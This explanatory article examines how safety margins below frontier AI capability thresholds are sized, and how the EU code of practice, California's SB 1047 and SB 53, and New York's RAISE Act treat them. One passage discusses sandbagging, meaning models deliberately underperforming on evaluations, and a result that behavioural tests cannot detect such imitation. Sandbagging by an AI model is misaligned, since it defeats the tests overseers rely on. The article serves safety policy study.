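# Safety margins below AI capability thresholds: how to size them, and whether the law should fix them

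## What a safety margin is and what it has to cover

In AI governance, a safety margin is a required gap between the capability a model shows in tests and the level at which it counts as dangerous. Developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, test them for a few abilities that could contribute to mass harm, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Once a model reaches a set level of one of these abilities, its developer must tighten security, restrict access and sometimes halt development. Tests often show less than a model can do, so a safety margin requires the model to score well below the dangerous level, to keep abilities discovered later from pushing it past that level.

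### Thresholds, tests and elicitation

The dangerous level is called a capability threshold, or red line. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as capabilities, specified in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. It adds that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine.

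OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, "High" and "Critical". A model crosses the High threshold when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model can cross the higher Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

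Developers turn a description of this kind into a measurement with capability tests, which range from automated question sets to trials in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. Suppose one such test runs from 0 to 100, experts have put the red line at 60, and a model scores 30. Another team then gives the same model better tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, and it scores 45 without any retraining. The extra 15 points are an unelicited gain, meaning capability that the model had, or could acquire with little effort, but that the original test did not show.

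Elicitation means drawing out such capability through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capability, argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation used is a claim about only one testing configuration. A score of 30, for example, is the model's score with the particular tools, prompts and budget used in the test.

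### Why a test cannot prove an upper limit

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers have not found a way to bring it out, a process called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to check whether elicitation has been optimal. They cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaw to exploiting 71% after researchers gave it better scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. OpenAI likewise describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in a passage that METR reproduces.

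The problem is harder if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, however hard the tester pushes. Such a test can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. The theorem concerns a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but does not guarantee it. The difficulty arises only when the model does not cooperate, so the simpler argument from imperfect elicitation is enough for a model that is trying its best.

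A margin can still be useful, though it is easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart note, testers need to consider only what people can elicit, so it would be enough for testers to be better at elicitation than any likely attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests fall short of that standard. They see no comparable limit for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester has found.

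### The margin and the alert threshold

If a score is a floor, anyone who relies on it has to add something. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the step plainly: take the test result, add a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would have given, and treat the sum as an upper bound. Written out, with *S* for the score, *M* for the margin and *T* for the capability threshold, a model passes if

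*S* + *M* < *T*.

With a red line of 60 and a margin of 20, a model must score below 40. The model in the example passes at 30, and it would still have been under the red line at 45. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate behind *M*, which is a judgement about how wrong the test might be, not a proof.

A margin also needs a scale. A single pass-or-fail test of a dangerous task doesn't provide one, because a model that barely failed gets the same result as one that was nowhere near passing. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe, uses "margin of safety" to mean that a system is far from having the dangerous capability. It suggests testing component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task to show that distance.

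An alert threshold is also set below the capability threshold, but crossing it only triggers closer assessment or precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a "Critical Capability Level", Google's term for a capability threshold, before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant, that plan may include moving the alert threshold. In the example, a score of 40 would bring the extra duties into force if it marked the edge of a safety margin, but would only oblige the developer to assess the model more closely if it were an alert threshold.

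### Four things a margin may have to absorb

In the example, the capability missed by the test is the gap between 30 and 45. Its size depends on how hard the testers tried compared with how hard others will try. This kind of error can only underestimate capability, because better elicitation reveals more and never less. The gap can also differ between risks within the same company. Google warns that its tests must be conservative because other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. It relaxes this requirement for the automation of AI research, where it does not expect outsiders to put in much more effort than it does.

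The margin also has to cover improvement between tests, because the developer keeps training and updating the model. This part of the margin should equal the pace of progress multiplied by the time until the next test. If scores rise by 2 points a month, a six-month interval calls for 12 points and a one-month interval for 2, so a developer can shrink this part of the margin by testing more often.

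Many developers measure the interval in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new training method needs half as much computation to reach the same performance, using it with the same amount of computation as before doubles the effective compute. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no metric for their effect. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests lighter tests each time effective compute doubles.

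After a model is released, users find better prompts and build better tools for it, often quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, warns that capabilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later. It proposes either leaving "buffer room" for such techniques or putting an expiry date on the test result. The expiry date works only if the developer can still act when the result expires.

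A company that serves a model from its own computers can restrict or withdraw it when a new technique appears. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because once it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, anyone can download, modify and keep a copy. The margin for an open-weight release therefore has to cover every later improvement. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin especially for these models, and gives the example of a line halfway to human expert level. The paper does not derive the halfway figure from data, so it is best read as an illustration of how much caution the paper recommends.

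Sampling error is the most familiar of the four and the easiest to handle. It arises because a test has a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have produced a slightly different score. If the model got 30 of 100 independent questions right, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39. With 1,000 questions and the same success rate, it narrows to about 27% to 33%. Raman and colleagues describe two ways to account for this when measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. One compares the threshold with the average result, and the other, which is more cautious, compares it with the upper end of the interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they call for a larger sample. Sampling error can push a score up as well as down, and adding questions reduces it. Adding questions doesn't correct for missed capability, however. If a model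 is tested without its tools, even 10,000 questions would only give a more precise measure of what it can do without them.

### When a margin gets credit for the wrong job

These four quantities have different causes, so there is no reason to expect one number to suit them all. The differences are easy to miss because several sources use the term "safety buffer" for different things. Google uses it in connection with the time before its next assessment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* uses it for under-elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart use it for the gap between early warning signs and the dangerous capability, which they think may be small or nonexistent. METR's template uses one margin to cover later improvements, under-elicitation and the possible failure of safeguards.

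Readers may therefore credit a company's margin with protection it was never meant to give. A margin sized for one source of error should get credit for covering only that source. Take the model that scores 30, under a rule with a margin of 20 that its designers sized for missed capability alone. The model passes with 10 points to spare. Better tools then add 15 points, six months of the developer's own updates add 12, and techniques that outsiders discover add 6. The model now stands at 63, over the red line, even though the estimate of missed capability was generous. Adding the gains together can overstate the total, because the same improvement may be counted twice. For example, a tool that outsiders invent in March may be one that the developer ships in April.

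### Two ways of being wrong

A rule with a margin can be over-inclusive, imposing duties on a model whose true capability is below the threshold, or under-inclusive, exempting a model whose true capability is at or above it. "True capability" here means the most that a determined user could get out of the model while the decision is in force. In the table, the red line stays at 60 and the margin at 20, and each cell contains an invented model.

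| | True capability below 60 | True capability 60 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Score below 40: no extra duties** | Correct. The model scores 30 and could reach 45. | Under-inclusion. The model scores 38 and could reach 63. |
| **Score 40 or above: extra duties** | Over-inclusion. The model scores 44 and could reach 52. | Correct. The model scores 55 and could reach 68. |

Widening the margin to 25 would catch the dangerous model that scores 38, along with any harmless model that scores between 35 and 39. Narrowing it to 15 would clear the harmless model that scores 44 but still miss the dangerous one. No margin can classify both correctly, because the dangerous model scores lower than the harmless one, and only a better test could correct that order.

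How much over-inclusion to accept depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to include too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running additional tests. That reasoning is sound for an alert threshold, where a false alarm leads to more testing, but weaker where a false alarm halts development.

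In practice, nobody can see which column a model belongs in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That finding does not establish that Astra is over the threshold. A rule that treats "cannot rule out" as "over" puts the model in the bottom row anyway, even though some of the models in that row will turn out to be harmless.

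Anyone who has to write or judge such a rule must therefore decide how large the margin should be and who should set it. The size depends on the sources of error the margin is supposed to cover and the harm each kind of mistake would do. Either the developer could set it, since it knows its model best and bears the burden of over-inclusion, or a regulator or legislature could set it on behalf of the people whom under-inclusion would harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a safety margin but leaves its size to the developer.

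## What existing laws and codes say about margins

The European clause on margins is Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the chapter for developers of the most advanced models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, also contained a margin, but legislators removed it before the final vote. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require no margin.

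### Measure 4.1 of the European code

Under Measure 4.1, a developer that has signed the code divides each serious risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or senior decision-makers. A developer may use different criteria for any other risk that does not suit tiers.

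The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in that decision. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take into account:

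- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the poor accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- weaknesses in safeguards, which people may circumvent, switch off or subvert.

Because the code mentions past accuracy, outsiders can use evidence to argue about the size of a margin. If a developer's last three test scores each turned out to be 10 points too low once users had worked with the model, a margin of 5 points for the next model would be hard to defend. But the code gives no formula for turning such a record into a margin.

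The mention of safeguards means that the European margin covers more than the required gap between a score and a red line. Measure 4.1 concerns whether the risk is acceptable, and safeguards can make it acceptable even when the model is highly capable. If the red line is 60, a model that scores 70 has no capability margin left, but its developer could still release it under the code if access controls and monitoring reduced the risk enough. The margin would then have to cover the chance that those safeguards fail, which a margin stated only in test points couldn't do.

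The developer chooses the size of the margin, within limits. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. A regulator could therefore object to a margin much smaller than other companies' margins. The regulator can make that comparison only if companies state their margins in comparable terms, and the code doesn't require a common unit.

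"Take into account" is also a fairly weak instruction. A developer could consider under-elicitation, conclude that its own testing was excellent, and add very little margin. It would have to justify that conclusion, but the code sets no minimum. The code comes closest to requiring a wider margin in a particular case with its rule on outside testers. If a developer searches for qualified independent evaluators and finds none, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the code does not specify how much wider the margin should be.

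The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting give no reason for leaving out a number. Their published statement describes the drafting process and the trade-offs they made under legal constraints, but does not discuss the margin. They recommend that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and such a review would be the natural time to add a number.

### What the developer has to report

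Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain its decision in a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example from the previous section, a developer might report that it chose its 20-point margin on the assumption that no new tool would add more than 15 points. If someone then built a tool that added 18, the developer would have to reopen its assessment.

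Measure 7.6 explicitly requires the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation per answer and better evaluation methods. If the developer itself changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

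The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay that includes the justification and the details of the margin. The AI Office also receives the test results, a description of the elicitation behind them and random samples of the model's output. It can therefore check whether a margin fits the testing, which matters because Appendix 3.2 of the code sets a separate standard for elicitation.

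The public sees much less. Developers have to publish a summary of the report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the code does not expressly require it to state the margin, so an outside researcher may be unable to tell whether a company's margin is 5 points or 25.

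### Appendix 2.2: declaring one model as safe as another

The code requires another margin when a developer seeks to avoid some duties by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out. The developer must know it well enough to make the comparison and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

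The new model must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The two models must also have no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount. Developers may lack information about the reference model or measure capabilities inaccurately, so Appendix 2.2 requires them to allow for this uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

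These conditions are awkward to combine. Suppose the reference model scores 30. Under the benchmark condition, the new model could score 30 or slightly more, because the code lets developers disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. With a 5-point margin, it could score no more than 25. The code does not say how wide the margin has to be before it overrides the allowance for minor increases.

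The answer matters because a model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation for the risk in question. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The appendix doesn't appear to stop a model that qualified this way from becoming the reference for the next one, provided it completed the rest of the assessment. Five successive increases of 2 points would then add up to 10, with no outside evaluator testing any of the five models. A developer could prevent this by measuring every new model against the original reference, but the code does not require that.

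### The code's legal force

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not explicitly provide for the margin. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce their risks. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out how to meet such duties. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on a code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard.

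Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. A company that has not signed still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code, and warns that the company may face more requests for information. A non-signatory that uses no margin would then have to explain how else it allows for errors in its tests.

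The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

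This kind of fine applies to breaches of the Act, but the margin appears only in the code. To fine a signatory for using a token margin, the Commission would probably have to argue that the company had failed to assess or reduce systemic risk properly under Article 55. That argument seems strongest where the company's own records showed that its tests usually underestimated its models' capabilities.

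### SB 1047 as first written

California's SB 1047 included a safety margin in its test for exempting developers from most of the bill's duties. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, under the original title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to models of similar performance. To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to judge this "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications".

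Hazardous capabilities included enabling a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it.

The test therefore contained several allowances for error. The definition of a hazardous capability already included what experts could draw out, "come close" required some distance from the line, and the reasonable margin required more. Post-training modifications required a further allowance. Suppose the red line is 60, "close" means within 5 points and the margin is 20. The model must then score below 35, before any allowance for later modifications. If the score already reflects expert fine-tuning, and the developer chose the 20 points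 to cover missed capability, part of the margin counts the same gain twice. The bill did not explain how to combine these allowances, so two careful developers could have reached very different cut-offs.

Checking the margin would have been easier than sizing it. A developer without an exemption had to write a safety protocol that identified the tests and results it would regard as sufficient, described in detail how the testing procedure incorporated the margin, and gave enough information for third parties to repeat the tests. The developer would send the protocol to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that claimed the exemption before training had to certify its reasons to the same body under penalty of perjury.

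The state would also have had some influence over the size of the margin. The Frontier Model Division could have issued guidance on developers' duties, and developers would have had to incorporate the applicable guidance when they judged a model before training, so the Division could have recommended a figure without new legislation. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or certain official and standard-setting bodies, had identified it by the time of release. A developer therefore couldn't have relied on a narrow margin after a competitor had shown that the same kind of test missed a great deal.

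The blog post *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that a developer could also claim the exemption without a test result of its own, by arguing that its planned model would be weaker than one that already had the exemption, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The planned model had to perform worse on every relevant benchmark. The bill set no minimum gap, but because each model had to be weaker than the one it was compared with, repeated comparisons could not gradually raise the permitted level of capability, as they might under the European route.

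### How the margin left the bill

California's SB 1047 kept the words "reasonable margin for safety" through the spring of 2024 while legislators changed the clauses around them. Under the version that the California Legislature published on April 8, a developer that had honestly but wrongly judged a model safe before training counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that amendments later that month replaced the "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption" and authorised, rather than required, developers to determine whether a model qualified.

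On June 5, the standard of proof changed in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was by then called. A developer no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The new standard was probably easier to meet, since no capability test can prove an upper limit. The bill kept the margin but allowed a developer to be less sure that the model was below it.

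The exemption itself was removed two weeks later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed abolishing it for two reasons. One came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and argued that developers had to judge a model before training it but could test it only afterward. The Chamber said this "perpetual catch-22" would stop them from training frontier models.

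The Chamber was right that nobody can test a model that does not exist, but the bill did not require a developer to have the exemption before training. The developer could start training if it met the bill's other duties, such as securing the model and being able to shut it down, and if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It could then test the finished model and claim the exemption.

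The committee's other, more fundamental reason was that the bill treated models above a certain amount of training computation as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Its amendments required every developer of a covered model to set up a governance programme and carry out a risk assessment. A rule that applies the same basic duties to every covered model doesn't need a capability threshold to decide which models are exempt, or a margin below that threshold. Such a rule is also over-inclusive by design, because it applies the same duties to harmless models above the computing threshold as to dangerous ones.

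*Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that removing the exemption probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety, particularly for developers behind the frontier, who could no longer claim the exemption before training. It added that a developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but would have to bear the extra costs anyway.

The bill the California Legislature passed at the end of August did not require developers to keep a safety margin. They had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and they could not release a model that posed such a risk. Their testing procedures still had to assess the risks of post-training modifications. A court judging reasonable care could consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly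 powerful models. If most of those companies had used margins, the lack of one might have counted against a developer, although the bill did not specify this.

The final bill no longer included the margin, but it strengthened outside scrutiny. It required annual independent audits from January 1, 2026, and gave the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted audit reports on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he cited concerns about which models it covered. The veto is poor evidence that margins are unworkable, because the margin had been removed from the bill three months earlier.

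### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower bill from Senator Wiener, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. It had passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the company and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

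SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards based on those assessments, and how they use outside assessors. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the law doesn't require it to leave any margin below them. A framework that treats a model as safe at a score of 59 when the threshold is 60 could satisfy SB 53, provided the company described its approach honestly.

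A margin can become binding under SB 53 if a company adopts one. The law requires the company to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework requires a model to score below 40 and the company passes one that scores 45, the company has broken its published rule. A violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only an "appropriate" margin. The company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

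New York's RAISE Act does not require a margin either. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to test whether people could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm. A margin is meant to allow for capability gains from changes like these, but the bill specified no distance from a threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets developers choose their own thresholds.

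### The numbers that the laws do contain

None of these laws fixes a numerical margin, although all of them contain precise figures. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses 10²⁶ together with a revenue threshold. These figures determine which models or companies the rules cover, not how far a model must stay from a dangerous capability. Congress has passed no statute that sets capability thresholds for frontier models, so there is no federal statutory margin either.

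Legislators can base rules on computing operations and revenue without deciding how to measure dangerous capability. A numerical margin would require agreement on both a scale of capability and a number on that scale. These laws and the European code let developers choose both.

| Text | Is a margin compulsory? | What it must allow for | Who sizes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measures 4.1 and 7.2 (2025) | Yes, for companies that sign | Later capability gains, under-elicitation, past inaccuracy, failing safeguards | The developer | The AI Office, using the full Model Report |
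| EU code, Appendix 2.2 (2025) | Yes, when a signatory declares a model "similarly safe or safer" | Measurement error and missing information about the reference model | The developer | The AI Office |
| SB 1047, February to early June 2024 (never became law) | Yes, to obtain the exemption | Not specified; the bill listed post-training modifications separately | The developer, with possible state guidance | The Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General |
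| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (vetoed) | No | No margin, but tests had to consider post-training modifications | Nobody | Independent auditors and the Attorney General could check the tests |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No | Whatever the developer's framework says | The developer, if it adopts one | The Attorney General; the public can read the framework |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | No | Whatever the developer's framework says | The developer, if it adopts one | State authorities |

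## Choosing the unit in which the margin is stated

The examples so far have measured the margin in points on a 100-point test. Developers have also used effective compute, months of post-training work, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and expert judgement. The unit determines which gains count against the margin and who can check the margin.

| Unit | How a developer measures it | Who can verify it | How it fails |
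|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Compares the model's performance in training with the trend for earlier models | The developer, or an inspector with its training records | It misses gains made after the main training run |
| Months of post-training work | Counts the time since the last full test | Anyone who knows the test dates | A month may bring a large gain or none |
| Test-score points | Runs a fixed set of questions or tasks | Anyone with the test and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer | Points have no fixed relation to danger, and the test stops measuring once models near the top |
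| Length of task | Times skilled people on each task, then sees which tasks the model completes | Anyone who can repeat both steps | People's times vary widely, and long tasks are expensive to build |
| Expert judgement | Asks specialists to weigh tests, trials and forecasts | Other specialists who see the same evidence | It gives no measured distance from the threshold |

Anthropic has used all five in some form since 2023, and the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy show how each has worked in practice.

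### A sixfold buffer and fourfold steps

Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, September 2023) sorted models into safety levels. ASL-3 was the first level to require safeguards that the company was still preparing. A model belonged in ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. It also belonged there if post-training work costing less than 1% as much as its training would make it meet either criterion.

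For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers therefore had to allow for up to $1 million of fine-tuning, tools and better prompting. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not change its level, because Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly undo that training within that budget. The rule included unelicited gains in the definition of the threshold itself, but only gains from techniques Anthropic knew about at the time.

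A separate buffer covered the time between tests. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 units, sees no warning and tests again at 396. The second test triggers, with the model still a factor of about 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue safely during the tests.

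Google left no such remainder in the first version of its framework, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to trigger before a model came within that distance of a critical level. In the example, a model tested at 99 units could reach 594 before the next test. A short delay or a small amount of missed capability would then have put it past the critical level of 600, unless Google had set its tests to trigger earlier than the formula required. Like Anthropic, Google counted some unelicited gains as part of a model's capability, namely those from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. Its 2026 framework uses alert thresholds to cover the gap between assessments.

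If a model triggered Anthropic's tests before the next safeguards were ready, the company had to pause training and analyse the risk. It could write new tests if it concluded that the model had triggered the old ones more than a factor of six too early. Its board had to approve that change before training resumed, which made it harder to replace the tests just because a model had triggered them.

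### The yellow lines for Claude 3

No test directly measures whether a model is a factor of six below danger, so Anthropic had to turn the buffer into pass marks, which its staff called yellow lines. Each yellow line was an easier test, which Anthropic chose so that any model that failed it would also fail a test for the red line.

For autonomy, Anthropic listed five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as fine-tuning an open-weight model to insert a hidden behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt. It crossed the yellow line if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic said it chose a conservative 50% to implement the safety buffer, but gave no calculation linking that figure to a factor of six.

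In its Claude 3 model card, Anthropic reported that Opus, the largest model in the family, had failed at least three of the five tasks. Each task was worth 20 percentage points, so that result alone is consistent with a model only one task short of the line. The one-in-ten rule added noise, because a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and the testers sometimes stopped sooner when the model was making no progress.

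Anthropic stated the biology lines as changes in scores. A model would cross one if people without expert knowledge answered advanced weapons-related questions over 25% more accurately with its help than with Google alone. It would cross the other if it improved by 25% on an earlier model, Claude 2.1, in either of two question sets. The card doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a proportion of the baseline score. With a baseline of 40%, the line would be 65% on the first reading and 50% on the second. Opus crossed neither line, but it did worse than Claude 2.1 on some biological design tests, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testing might not have drawn out Opus's full ability.

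The cyber line combined a score with a judgement. To reach it, a model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of six categories, and Anthropic's security researchers had to find that its successful attempts showed professional-level intuition. Opus scored 30% on one task, but only with substantial hints, and the expert advisers were not concerned.

The card describes the thresholds as including extra margin for imperfect elicitation. But Anthropic had sized the policy's sixfold buffer for the interval between tests, which could use up a factor of four. Its teams also estimated informally how Opus would perform after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put the chance of crossing the autonomy line at about 30%, the chance of crossing at least one of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lines also at about 30%,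 and the chance for cyber at 5%. These figures were rough because the company was still revising the lines, but they suggest that three months of elicitation work could have used up much of the distance to a yellow line.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer with more general requirements. Testers had to match the resources of realistic attackers and informally forecast how far training and elicitation would raise the results by the next round of testing. The company had to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold, as it later did with Claude Opus 4.

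Anthropic kept the fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger for full testing, but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It dropped the sixfold buffer because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer a model needed.

The company's own record supports that reason. Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year, on a web page that it updates with each revision of the policy. It did not design the tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

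Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, wrote in an online discussion that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them past. That argument is plausible for the models of 2024. It is weaker as a general defence because it depends on knowing the distance to the thresholds, and Anthropic had just said that it could not predict the necessary buffer with confidence.

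The old sixfold buffer would also have been too small for the new six-month schedule. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or a factor of about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. If those gains come on top of a fourfold increase between tests, the total is a factor of about 5.3 after three months, which the buffer covers, but about 6.9 after six months, which exceeds it.

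However, dropping the number made the buffer harder to audit. When the policy named a figure, Anthropic could compare test results with it and report that one set of tests had not established the buffer. "Sufficiently far" gives an auditor no figure for that comparison.

### Gains that effective compute does not record

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through metrics such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls fairly regularly as training computation rises, so a developer can estimate how much computation its older methods would have needed to reach a new model's loss.

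Tools do not change a model's loss, because its weights stay the same. Effective compute would therefore not reflect the 15 points that the model in the running example gained from better tools. It also does not reflect gains from longer reasoning, because the model does that extra computation after training, when it answers a question.

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, changes the model's weights. But it can make the model much better at finding software flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so loss is a poor measure of the gain. Anthropic's 2024 definition refers to improvements in a pretrained model, meaning one that has not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

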